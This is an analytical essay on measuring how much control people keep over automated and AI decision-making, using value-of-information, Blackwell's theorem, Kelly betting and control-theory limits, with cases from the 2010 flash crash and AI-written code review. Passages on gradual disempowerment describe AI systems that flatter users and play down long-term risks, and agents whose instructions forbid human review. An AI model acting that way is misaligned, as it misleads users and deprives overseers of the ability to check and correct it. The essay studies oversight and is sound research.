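In November 2026, the nonprofit METR published a review based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. The review found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted much of the review, so METR's work is harder to check. The finding about speed also doesn't confirm how many agents were running or what counts as one of their decisions.

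*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would fill some of these gaps, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. It points out that most existing data come from tests of what AI models can do, which may not reflect how much work companies hand over to them. The number of decisions a system makes depends on whether companies use it, so a program much simpler than these models can still decide millions of loan applications.

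## When a bit matters to a decision

A loan decision and the choice of an advertisement can each carry 1 bit, although the loan matters far more to the person affected. Shannon deliberately left this difference out of his measure, calling the meaning of messages "irrelevant to the engineering problem". But judging whether people steer an institution requires knowing the stakes of each decision as well as the number of bits.

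### A dam and a bridge

Suppose a government is considering a site for a dam, and its engineers think there is a 90 per cent chance that the ground is safe. The dam would bring a net benefit of $100 million if the ground is safe, but would fail and cost $1 billion if it isn't. The government also has to paint a bridge in one of eight colours, each equally likely to be the public's favourite. The favourite would be worth $1 million to the public, and any other colour would be worth nothing.

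A reliable message about the site carries 0.47 bits, while one naming the favourite colour carries 3. To find what the message about the dam is worth, compare what the government can expect with and without it:

1. **Without the message.** Building has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −$10 million. Not building has a payoff of zero, so the government doesn't build.
2. **With the message.** Nine times in ten, the government learns that the site is safe, builds the dam and gains $100 million. Otherwise it leaves the site alone. The expected payoff is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = $90 million.
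3. **The difference.** The message is worth 90 − 0 = $90 million.

Without a message about the bridge, the government has a one in eight chance of picking the right colour, so its expected gain is $0.125 million. With the message it always gets $1 million, so the message is worth $0.875 million. Per bit, the message about the dam is worth about 650 times as much.

The $90 million comes from being able to build on ground that turns out to be safe. None of it comes from preventing a disaster, because a cautious government wouldn't have built the dam anyway, so the value would be the same if a failure cost $5,000 million.

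The engineers' initial odds affect the value and the number of bits differently:

| Chance that the site is safe | Choice without the message | Bits | Value of the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Don't build | 1.00 | $50 million |
| 80% | Don't build | 0.72 | $80 million |
| 90% | Don't build | 0.47 | $90 million |
| 95% | Build | 0.29 | $50 million |
| 99% | Build | 0.08 | $10 million |

The information is most valuable at a probability of about 91 per cent, where building and not building look equally good, even though the number of bits is highest at even odds.

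Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, set out this kind of calculation in the 1960s. The *value of information* is the gain in expected payoff from receiving a message before deciding. In symbols,

V = E[max E(u | a, m)] − max E(u | a)

Here u is the payoff, a is the action and m is the message. Each "max" means choosing the best action, and the outer E averages over the possible messages.

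*ECE 307*, an engineering course at the University of Illinois, compares a source that is always right to a clairvoyant. In its example, an investor's best choice without a forecast is a high-risk stock. A forecast that the market will rise doesn't change that choice, so a clairvoyant is worth paying only because the forecast might have been different.

Less reliable advice can be worth nothing. If the dam site is 99 per cent likely to be safe, a warning from a surveyor who is right only 70 per cent of the time lowers that likelihood to about 98 per cent, so the government should build whatever the surveyor says.

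### When one source is better for everyone

The value of information depends on the decision, so it is useful to know when one source is better whatever the decision. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses a definition from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, under which one source is more informative than another if everyone can do at least as well with it in every decision problem.

Blackwell's theorem says that one source is at least as useful as another for every decision exactly when its user can imitate the other by adding random errors, which mathematicians call *garbling*. For example, a minister who has a clinic's original report could randomly reverse its answer 5 per cent of the time and get something equivalent to a careless clerk's copy, so nobody can gain by choosing the copy. Blackwell's 1951 proof of the full equivalence covered only questions with two possible answers,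 and he later extended it.

In most pairs of sources, neither is a garbled version of the other. For example, a cautious surveyor might always recognise unsafe ground but wrongly reject one safe site in ten, while a lenient surveyor approves every safe site but also approves one unsafe site in ten.

At 90 per cent odds, the cautious surveyor supplies 0.28 bits about the site and the lenient one 0.39. If a failure costs $1,000 million, the cautious surveyor's advice is worth $81 million and the lenient one's $80 million. If a failure costs $500 million, the cautious surveyor's advice is worth $41 million and the lenient one's $45 million. The better choice therefore depends on the cost of a failure, which doesn't affect the number of bits.

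Garbling a report can't add bits, but one report can carry fewer bits than another without being a garbled version of it. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the source with more bits is worth less. Its probabilities can be applied to a town with one repair crew. There is a 3/8 chance that nothing needs repair, a 3/8 chance that the water main is leaking and a 1/4 chance that the bridge is cracked. Sending the crew to the right place is worth 1 point.

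| Report | What it implies | Best place to send the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector A says 0 | Half nothing, half main | Main |
| Inspector A says 1 | A quarter nothing, a quarter main, half bridge | Bridge |
| Inspector B says 0 | Three-quarters nothing, a quarter main | Main |
| Inspector B says 1 | Half main, half bridge | Either |

Each inspector says 0 half the time. Inspector A's report carries 0.31 bits and raises the expected score from 3/8 to 1/2. Inspector B's report carries 0.66 bits but leaves the expected score at 3/8, the same as always sending the crew to the main. Most of B's extra information is about whether anything needs repair, which doesn't affect where the crew should go.

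QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes an equivalent condition, which requires the better source to reduce uncertainty at least as much as the other under every measure in a very large family. Counting bits isn't enough, partly because entropy is only one of these measures. A source can do better on entropy and worse on a measure that reflects somebody's actual decision.

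Other, weaker definitions can rank more pairs. Rosenthal (2025), in *Prior-Free Blackwell*, considers someone who sees the overall distribution of reports and judges each action by its worst possible result. In this ranking, the two surveyors are equally informative. If the cautious surveyor rejects 19 per cent of a very large number of sites, a ministry that knows the error rates can work out that 10 per cent are unsafe, and it could work out the same figure from the lenient surveyor's totals. The ministry could use that figure to set a national safety budget, but not to decide where to build.

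### When bits and value coincide

Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, found a case in which the number of bits does measure value. A gambler has a private wire that carries baseball results before other people know them. The teams are evenly matched, and the gambler can still bet at even money.

If the wire is always right, he can bet everything and double his money each time. After N bets he has 2ᴺ times what he started with, so each bit doubles his capital. If the wire is wrong one time in ten, betting everything would eventually ruin him. Kelly showed that he should bet a fraction of his capital equal to the chance of a correct result minus the chance of a wrong one, which is 80 per cent here. His capital then grows in the long run at a rate of

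0.9 × log₂ 1.8 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.2 = 0.53 doublings per bet

The wire also carries 0.53 bits per game. After ten bets, he would typically have about 40 times his original capital.

The number of bits matches their value here because the gambler can reinvest his winnings and vary his stakes. Kelly gives the counter-example of a man whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. With a perfect wire, he gains a dollar a week from 1 bit. With a wire that is right 60 per cent of the time, he gains 20 cents a week on average from 0.03 bits. The second wire carries 97 per cent less information than the first but is worth only 80 per cent less to him.

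An investor's position can resemble the first gambler's, although trading fees complicate the result. A government deciding whether to build a dam is usually in a different position, because it can't build 80 per cent of a dam and reinvest the proceeds in the next one. Kelly criticised engineers who had designed radar detectors to maximise the rate of information without showing that this was the right goal.

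### How few bits are enough

*Rate-distortion theory*, another branch of information theory that Shannon developed, asks how few bits a message needs if the receiver can tolerate some errors. Here "distortion" means the average cost of errors, rather than the welfare ratio used to compare voting rules. If X is the truth and Y is the version the receiver reconstructs, the minimum is

R(D) = min I(X; Y), subject to an average error cost of at most D

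Suppose 10,000 clinics each report whether they have vaccine, and yes and no are equally likely. A perfect record takes 10,000 bits. If the ministry can accept mistakes about 1,000 clinics, it needs only about 5,300. Collecting 8,000 answers and guessing the other 2,000 would also produce about 1,000 mistakes, but it would take 8,000 bits. Getting close to 5,300 requires encoding many clinics' answers together.

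Sending vaccine to a clinic that already has some wastes a trip, but missing an empty clinic leaves patients unprotected. If the ministry accepts 1,000 wasted trips but no missed clinics, the minimum rises to about 6,100 bits. The number of bits needed therefore depends on which errors people will tolerate, and a finance minister and a patient may disagree about that.

### Bits that keep a system going

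In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) try to identify meaningful bits without relying on anybody's payoffs. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its surroundings that it needs to keep existing.

Their test is to scramble the information and measure the loss of *viability*, which is how well the system maintains itself. That loss is the value of the information. Suppose birds remember where they hid food in a forest. If researchers moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would no longer match its surroundings and it would be more likely to starve. Moving rocks between fields would make almost no difference to whether they crumbled within a year, so their information has almost no value.

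Partial scrambling shows which bits matter. Suppose an animal has 1,001 bits of information about its environment, and 1 of them specifies which of two places has food. If the other 1,000 make no difference to its survival, only that 1 bit is semantic information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated an agent that starts in the middle of five locations and knows which one contains food, which amounts to 2.32 bits of information. Because the agent can eat anything within one step, it only needs to know whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or in one of the three middle locations. That takes 1.37 bits, so about 60 per cent of its information is meaningful.

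This idea might work for an institution, since Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that a viability function should be well defined for any physical system, even a city. A health ministry could test it in a simulation, using past records. The ministry would shuffle 200 clinics' reports so that each report carried another clinic's name, then calculate how many more clinics would have run out of vaccine. It could also shuffle only some details to find out which ones mattered.

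It is hard to choose a measure of viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use the negative of the system's entropy, because living things can survive in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their atoms. They acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival. It would be a poor measure for a ministry, because a closed office is perfectly predictable and would therefore score as highly viable.

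Measuring the ministry's survival wouldn't help much either. A ministry can keep its budget for years while ignoring the people it serves, and a repressive government may depend on information about its opponents. The ministry could measure vaccine shortages instead, but it would be choosing a goal from outside the system, which Kolchinsky and Wolpert wanted to avoid.

The scrambling test is still useful with an outside goal. Howard's calculation assumes that people make the best use of a message, so a message can never have negative value. Scrambling tests how the system actually behaves, so its result can be negative. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it, and would do better without the information. A ministry that sent vaccine to whichever clinics already had the most would also get a negative result. The test is practical for an office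 with a measurable task and good records, but a single figure for a whole state would depend almost entirely on the chosen goal.

### How a short message can direct a lot of activity

A message can be short when the receiver already has most of the information needed to act on it. Suppose a city has four flood plans of 50,000 words each. At 1 bit per character, each plan contains about 250,000 bits. The mayor can put one into effect with a 2-bit order, and 5,000 people may spend the next week carrying it out. This is *leverage*, the use of a few bits to direct a lot of activity.

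Votes work similarly. A voter choosing between two parties sends at most 1 bit, but each party has a programme that covers taxes, schools and hospitals. Laws and standing instructions, like the earlier rule against lending to anyone under eighteen, also give leverage.

Leverage doesn't increase the number of outcomes that a message can select. With 2 bits, the mayor can choose among four plans. If none of them covers a flood that threatens a single street, she needs to send a longer message or have someone write a fifth.

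The stronger objection is that the people who wrote the plans supplied most of the information. Suppose a council picks two of 1,000 possible school levies for the ballot. Its choice carries up to 18.9 bits, while the voters' choice between the two carries at most 1 bit. If both levies fall mainly on tenants, voters can't shift most of the burden to landlords.

Control of the menu can even decide the result when voters choose at every stage. Suppose three equally large groups rank a library, a pool and a park as follows:

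- Group 1: library, pool, park
- Group 2: pool, park, library
- Group 3: park, library, pool

Two groups out of three prefer the library to the pool, two prefer the pool to the park, and two prefer the park to the library. The chair holds one vote between two of the options, then a second between the winner and the remaining option. If everyone votes sincerely, the option left until last wins, so a chair who knows the rankings can choose any of the three. Specifying that choice takes 1.58 bits. Once the chair has set the order, the votes add no information for anyone who knows both the order and the rankings.

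Officials gain the same kind of power when they interpret a law. Suppose a law requires "reasonable" pollution controls at 1,000 factories, and officials choose one of four treatments for each. Their choices can carry up to 2,000 bits that weren't in the law.

However, the public sometimes influences menu writers. A party that wants to win will study polls and drop unpopular policies, so some of the bits in its programme come from voters. The mutual information between the menu and what people want measures how many. Much of the 18.9 bits may reflect residents' wishes if the two levies came from a survey of residents, but they may reflect only the council treasurer's wishes if she chose the levies alone.

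### Weighting a channel

Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematics of Communication*, argues that communication either affects conduct or has no discernible effect at all. This suggests a way to weight the bits in a channel:

1. Name the decision, the available options and the people whose gains and losses count. Money is a convenient unit, but what people are willing to pay also depends on their purchasing power.
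2. Work out what the receiver would do if the channel didn't exist. Include anything the receiver would learn from other sources.
3. For each possible message, find out what the receiver would actually do.
4. Combine messages that lead to the same action, and count the bits that remain. For the levy vote, at most 1 bit remains if the council looks only at which side won.
5. Multiply the chance that the channel changes the decision by the average gain when it does. Count a change for the worse as a negative gain.
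6. Record separately who chose the options and who interprets the instruction.

The table applies this to the dam, the bridge and a 20-question poll that officials commission and then ignore. The poll carries about 4 bits per question.

| Message | Bits received | Bits that affect the decision | Chance of changing the decision | Average gain from a change | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the dam site is safe | 0.47 | 0.47 | 90% | $100 million | $90 million |
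| The favourite bridge colour | 3 | 3 | 87.5% | $1 million | $0.875 million |
| The ignored poll | 80 | 0 | 0% | None | $0 |

The message about the dam supplies less than 1 per cent of the bits and 99 per cent of the value.

The second step is to ask what would happen without the channel, because people often act on a message before it arrives. A mayor who expects voters to punish her for a new tax may drop it months before the election. She then wins comfortably, and the votes seem to have changed nothing, but she would have introduced the tax if there had been no election.

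## Comparing human input with machine decisions

The *control-bandwidth ratio* is the amount of information people send divided by the number of decisions machines make, in bits of human input per machine decision. A falling ratio doesn't necessarily mean that people are losing control, because a single country can have almost any ratio depending on what one counts, and even a very low ratio can be harmless if mistakes grow slowly.

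### Building the ratio

Suppose a country has 100 million voters, and its automated systems make a million decisions a second, close to the earlier estimate for online advertising auctions. If each voter fills in a 3-bit ballot every four years, the electorate sends

100,000,000 × 3 bits ÷ 126,000,000 seconds ≈ 2.4 bits per second

and the ratio is 2.4 millionths of a bit per decision. Other ways of counting the human input give very different results:

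| Human input | Bits per second | Bits per machine decision |
|---|---|---|
| The tally of a two-way race every four years | About 10⁻⁷ | About 10⁻¹³ |
| Ballots of 3 bits every four years | 2.4 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| An hour of attention a week from each voter | 6 million | 6 |

In the first row, the tally carries about 14 bits because each vote is modeled as a fair coin toss. The last row is based on 10 bits per second from each voter for one hour a week.

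The largest figure is more than ten trillion times the smallest. Measured by the tally, people supply one bit for every nine trillion decisions, while their attention could supply more than one bit per decision, enough for a yes/no verdict on each. The attention figure is an upper limit, because voters need most of the hour to learn about the issues.

The number of machine decisions is uncertain too. In the advertising example, counting the companies' settings instead of the individual auctions reduced the number of independent choices by a factor of about 69,000. Combining this with the uncertainty about human input gives a range of more than 18 orders of magnitude.

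A ballot also covers many subjects. If an analyst divides the same 2.4 bits per second by the decisions in advertising, then by those in banking and policing, she counts the voters' input three times.

Some of these problems disappear if the analyst keeps to one definition and tracks the ratio over time. If the number of decisions grows tenfold and the ballots stay the same, the ratio falls to a tenth, whether she started with 6 bits or 10⁻¹³. This works only if what counts as a decision stays the same. As with token counts, a new model that splits the same job into more steps would lower the ratio even though nobody had lost influence.

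### The argument for the ratio

Suppose officials at a benefits office decide 40,000 claims a year and get 1 per cent wrong. Supervisors check 2,000 claims at random and find about 20 of the 400 mistakes. The office then installs software that decides 4 million claims a year with the same error rate. The supervisors still check 2,000 claims and find about 20 mistakes, but the total number of mistakes is now 40,000. The share they catch falls from 5 per cent to 0.05 per cent because they check the same number of claims while the office decides 100 times as many.

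In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that people could permanently lose influence over economies, cultures and states even if no AI system tries to seize power. In their account, firms and governments that hand work to AI would outcompete those that don't, and the work would be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee closely.

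According to Kulveit and his co-authors, people keep institutions working for them in two ways. One is explicit, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other is implicit and comes from institutions' need for people. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour and about 70 per cent is consumer spending, so companies have to employ people and make things they want. Governments need taxpayers, clerks and soldiers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens, and Kulveit and his co-authors cite them as a sign of what could happen if most tax revenue came from AI.

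The control-bandwidth ratio counts only explicit human input. If a government expects a soldier to refuse to fire on a crowd, it won't give the order, so the soldier may never have to say anything. Replacing the soldier with an autonomous weapon removes this limit on the government without changing the number of bits anybody sends.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, how much money AI systems spend without supervision, and how well democratic procedures still influence outcomes. They don't propose counting bits. The third measure comes closest to measuring control, but it is also the hardest to quantify.

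### Is handing over decisions the same as losing control?

Some critics think delegation can give people more control. According to *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the Alignment Forum, an AI system that reliably pursues people's interests could manage complicated problems better than they can. A patient is more likely to get what she wants if a good surgeon makes the hundred decisions in an operation than if she makes them herself, even though she would have less control as measured by the ratio.

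The same notes argue that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment need either AI systems that don't do what people want or a small group of people taking most of the power. Even if nobody earned wages, people would still own companies and could tax income from AI. The leaders of a few powerful states and companies would also have good reason to stop a process that was about to disempower them. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the point about taxes and reply that if citizens relied on the state for income, the state would gain power over them just as it stopped needing their work.

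The disagreement is partly about who has to lose control. Suppose 20 executives direct all of a country's AI systems and nobody else has a say. The country's ratio could be the same as if the whole population had shared in giving those instructions, because it is calculated from the total number of bits, regardless of who sent them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects instead that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out opposition that could slow or reverse it. People who lose their jobs or distrust a system may protest, organise or vote for restrictions. Human input can therefore rise sharply when something goes wrong, and a ratio measured in a quiet year would not reflect this capacity to respond. However, people may lose some of that capacity if AI makes strikes ineffective and helps governments prevent protests, as Kulveit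 and his co-authors fear.

The critical notes also describe a version of the scenario that their writer finds more plausible, in which companies compete to sell AI systems that flatter users and play down long-term risks, and most users come to prefer them. People might then give more instructions than ever, but they would base them on bad information. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, a more supportive reply, describes the problem as major and identifies no good solution.

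It is also unclear how much control people have now. Even if most citizens of a democracy wanted a particular company to close a data centre, they might not succeed, because the company would have legal protections. A low ratio today therefore doesn't show that people have lost control unless we know how much they had before.

### What control requires in theory

Control theorists have worked out how much information is needed to keep a system steady. The oldest of the results used here is W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, which sets a limit on what a regulator can do with a given number of responses. In bits,

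H(outcomes) ≥ H(disturbances) − H(responses)

as long as different disturbances would lead to different outcomes under the same response.

Suppose a river rises by a whole number of metres from 1 to 8, each equally likely. A dam keeper can do nothing or open a gate that lowers the water by 4 metres. If she opens it whenever the rise is 5 metres or more, the rise downstream is always between 1 and 4 metres. The river's rise has 3 bits of entropy, her response has 1, and the rise downstream has the remaining 2. The dam would need eight settings to keep the water downstream at the same height every time.

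A program could choose among those eight settings without asking her. Ashby's law therefore limits what people and machines can do together, but it doesn't determine how much of the variety has to come from people.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare a controller that acts blindly with one that first observes the system. They prove that

ΔH(observing) ≤ ΔH(blind) + I(X; C)

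Here ΔH is the reduction in the system's entropy, and I(X; C) is the information the controller has about the system's state. Each bit of this information can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what the controller could remove without observing the system.

Suppose a building has a million lamps, each equally likely to be on or off, and a caretaker wants them all off. If every lamp has a button that reverses its state, he has to learn the state of each one, which takes a million bits. If the building has a master switch, he can turn them all off without knowing which ones are on.

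People can keep the ability to stop an automated system long after they have lost the ability to correct its individual decisions. A court can suspend a benefits program with one order, whatever the program has been doing. Finding out which of a million past refusals were wrong is much harder. If 1 per cent were wrong and the mistakes were independent, identifying them all would take about 81,000 bits of information.

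Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that reducing entropy isn't enough for control, since a benefits office that refuses every claim is perfectly predictable.

### Errors that grow

The *data-rate theorem* adds time to this picture. In the simplest case, an error multiplies by a factor A at each step unless somebody corrects it. As *Rate-cost tradeoffs in control* (2016) explains, a controller can keep such an error within bounds only if it receives more than log₂ A bits per step. If a linear system has several independent kinds of error, the requirement is

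R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|

where R is the rate of information, and the sum covers every growth factor λᵢ whose size is greater than 1. Errors that shrink by themselves add nothing to the requirement.

Suppose the gap between the number of new homes a ministry plans and the number needed doubles every year unless someone corrects it. Officials know only that the gap lies in a range 1,000 homes wide. A year later, the range is 2,000 homes wide. They can learn from a 1-bit message which half contains the gap, then adjust the plan and return to a range of 1,000. They need slightly more than 1 bit a year to handle new disturbances too.

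*Control Capacity* (2017) uses binary digits to explain why. Each doubling moves every digit of the error up one place, so a digit that was too small to matter begins to matter. The controller needs a new bit each time to learn that digit.

A message of 3 bits every four years, such as the name of the winner in an eight-candidate race, isn't enough to keep the range from growing. Over four years the range grows from 1,000 homes to 16,000, and three bits can divide it by 8, which leaves 2,000. The range left after each election is twice the range left after the previous one, so after five elections it is 32,000 homes.

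If the uncertainty instead grew by a fixed 100 homes a year, the same 3 bits would be more than enough. The range would settle at about 57 homes after each election and about 457 just before the next. So an election schedule that is frequent enough for one problem can be far too infrequent for another.

Using the 14-bit tally instead of the winner's name would supply 3.6 bits a year, apparently as many as the ministry needs, but these bits help only if they are about the housing gap. A vote for a president carries very little information about that gap. *Stabilization of Linear Systems Over Gaussian Networks* (2013) therefore states the requirement in terms of *directed information*, which measures how much information about the system each new message gives the controller beyond what it already had from earlier messages.

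Delay and noise make control harder. *Event-Triggered Stabilization of Linear Systems Under Bounded Bit Rates* (2014) notes that neither delays nor unknown disturbances can lower the bit rate needed to stabilize a system. Even if ballots were perfectly informative, the housing gap would still grow 16-fold between elections. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that, with a noisy channel, very large errors can remain fairly common even when the controller keeps the system stable in a weaker sense.

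The number of decisions doesn't appear in any of these formulas. *Minimum data rate for stabilization of linear systems with parametric uncertainties* (2014) states that the critical rate depends only on the product of the unstable growth factors. If the ministry's software approves a million building applications a year instead of a thousand, and the housing gap still doubles annually, officials still need 1 bit a year.

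The control-bandwidth ratio is the right measure in one special case, when each decision makes the error grow by a fixed proportion. Suppose a program learns from its own past decisions, and each one increases its error by a millionth. With a million decisions a year, the error grows by a factor of 2.7 and people need to supply about 1.4 bits a year. With a billion decisions a year, they need to supply about 1,400 bits. The minimum in both cases is 1.4 bits per million decisions, so a lower ratio would mean control was failing.

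Societies aren't linear systems, so this theorem can't prove that any particular election is too infrequent. For example, the number of people who wrongly lose a benefit can't keep doubling once everybody has lost it, and people change their behaviour when things go wrong. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) stresses that in nonlinear systems, holding the system at one point is a fundamentally different problem from keeping it within a region, whereas in linear systems similar methods work for both. The theorem is most useful for showing which quantities to measure.

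### Thermostats, spam filters and rigged elections

A thermostat that checks the temperature every minute makes about 43,000 decisions a month. If its owner picks one of 16 settings once a month, she supplies at most 4 bits, or about a ten-thousandth of a bit per decision. She still controls the temperature, because the thermostat corrects small changes itself and she can feel when it fails.

A spam filter is similar, but its user sees only some of its mistakes. Suppose it sorts 10,000 messages a year and she corrects 20. Her corrections carry about 0.02 bits per message. She notices an advertisement in her inbox and can mark it as spam, but she may never find out that the filter hid a job offer. The ratio is a single number, so it doesn't show how much her control differs between these two kinds of mistake.

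Rigging an election can remove voters' control without changing the ratio. If officials collect the ballots but announce a winner they chose beforehand, voters still fill in 3-bit ballots every four years, and machines make as many decisions as before. Mutual information between the votes and the announced result would fall to zero and reveal the rigging, but it would not fall if officials always declared the loser the winner.

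### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell extremely fast and then recovered most of their losses within minutes. Staff at the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated the crash and reported the results in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the crash was triggered by a trader's program selling 75,000 E-Minis, which are contracts on the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. If 100,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 9,000 in the next. If its selling set off more trading and volume doubled, it would try to sell 18,000. The program received plenty of data about volume but ignored the price, which would have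 shown that something was wrong.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the exchange's automatic safeguard stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. Selling pressure then eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The program kept selling until 2:51.

A single stop signal, which can carry at most 1 bit, paused all E-Mini trading, whatever each trader was doing. People had designed the safeguard in advance, but software triggered it, and no vote or meeting could have acted in time. The signal mattered because it came quickly and applied to the whole market.

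Counting investors' orders would have given a misleading picture of human input during the crash. FOW reports that between 2:32 and 2:45, among investors whose trades changed their long-term holdings, sellers sold a net total of about 80,000 contracts and buyers bought about 50,000, respectively 13 and 10 times the levels at the same time on the previous three days. By this measure, human input was unusually high as the crash developed, but some of these investors, including the original seller, used programs to trade.

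People also had trouble seeing current prices during the crash. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) reports that the New York Stock Exchange's public quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more, while its private feeds were delayed by an average of 0.008 seconds. Sending more data through the slow feed wouldn't have helped traders who needed the current price.

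After the Flash Crash, Chilton called for "deep breath mechanisms" that would briefly halt trading when prices moved too violently, in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

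### When code doubles and reviewers don't

Software development offers a more recent test, because companies keep records of the code and the people who check it. A developer usually submits changes as a *pull request*, which colleagues can review before they merge it into the main program. If the change causes problems, they can revert it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025. About 90 per cent of the company's pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

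The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. The company made up the difference mostly with automated review:

| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests that developers merged | 91% | 85% |

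The share of pull requests with a written human comment almost halved, but the number with such a comment rose by about two-thirds because there were so many more pull requests. People therefore sent more information in total but less per change. Many of the other reviews were approvals without comment, which tell the developer very little if nearly every review ends in approval.

He and colleagues found no sudden drop in code quality, though one might expect more bad code to get through if a low ratio meant a loss of control. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature.

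These results are only partly reassuring. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality when the reviewers who decide what to merge have changed. Reverts fell as a share of pull requests, but the number per developer still rose by about 40 per cent. None of the measures would reveal a security hole that nobody had noticed or code that will be hard to maintain in five years. He and his co-authors also describe the company as an unusually favourable place to use AI, so other companies may do worse.

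In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers reported that AI-written code had increased their reviewing work, and that fatigue could lead them to skip reviews or do them superficially. Those who used AI to help with reviews didn't report less difficulty keeping up. The paper also quotes one company's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid human review. After someone had requested such code, the ratio would be close to zero, but the code's quality would depend on the tests and on how easily people could undo a mistake.

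### A better indicator

The data-rate theorem suggests comparing the information people supply with the growth of the errors they need to correct. One could call the difference the *correction margin*:

M = I − Σ log₂ gᵢ

I is how many bits of new information about the errors reach someone able and willing to correct them each year. Each gᵢ is the factor by which one kind of error would grow in a year if nobody intervened, counting only factors above 1. A negative margin means people are falling behind. A positive margin makes control possible but doesn't guarantee it.

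Suppose the benefits program learns from its own past refusals, and its wrongful refusals double every three months. They would grow 16-fold in a year, so officials would need more than 4 bits of information over that year. Monthly audits that each supply 0.5 bits would give them 6 bits, a margin of +2. If officials ignored every other audit, they would get 3 bits, a margin of −1. If the program handled ten times as many claims, neither margin would change unless the extra claims also made the errors grow faster.

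A single margin would still hide a good deal, so an estimate should also report:

- **The delay.** If officials need a year to change the program, the errors will be 16 times as common by the time they do.
- **The correction rate.** This is the share of known errors that people's instructions remove before a deadline. It would be zero for voters trying to remove a government that rigs elections, however informative their ballots were.
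- **Whose instructions work.** A company's executives may be able to correct a program while its customers can't.
- **Who can refuse.** A count of the people whose cooperation an institution needs would cover some of the implicit influence that bits leave out.

The growth rates are the hardest part to measure, because a responsible office won't let errors spread to measure their growth. Past incidents and tests on copies of the system can give estimates. These estimates can't include errors that nobody has thought of, and people may disagree about what counts as an error. A cautious official may want to reduce wrongful payments, while claimants care more about wrongful refusals.

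### How to test the indicator

A useful study would separately vary the number of machine decisions, the growth of errors and the information people receive. In real organisations these often change together, so it is hard to tell which one matters.

Researchers could recruit 200 software teams and give each a test copy of a program that AI agents maintain. They would plant a harmless faulty rule in one file and let it spread to others. They would then assign the teams at random to eight equal groups, covering every combination of three conditions:

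1. The agents make either 10,000 or 100,000 decisions a day.
2. The number of affected files doubles either every two days or every week.
3. Reviewers receive a short report on the program's behaviour either daily or weekly.

The main outcome would be whether a team removes the fault before it reaches about 1,000 files. The fault would spread that far in 20 days in the fast condition and ten weeks in the slow one. The researchers would calculate each team's control-bandwidth ratio and correction margin beforehand, and publish both sets of predictions.

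The first condition distinguishes between the two indicators, because ten times as many decisions would cut the ratio to a tenth but leave the margin unchanged. If the teams with more decisions succeeded just as often, the result would favour the margin. If they succeeded less often, the ratio would reflect something the margin does not, perhaps that a fault is harder to find among more output. With 100 teams on each side, a fall in the success rate from 80 to 60 per cent would be about three times the typical sampling error, so the study could detect it fairly reliably.

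An experiment with planted faults can't show how organisations cope with problems nobody planned. In a second stage, researchers could calculate both indicators for several hundred organisations, then check two years later which better predicted serious errors that people failed to correct. The records would have to cover security incidents and complaints from outsiders as well as reverts, which were missing from He et al.'s data. Researchers should also compare both indicators with a simpler measure, such as the share of decisions that a person reviews, because there is little reason to estimate bits if the simpler measure predicts failures equally well.
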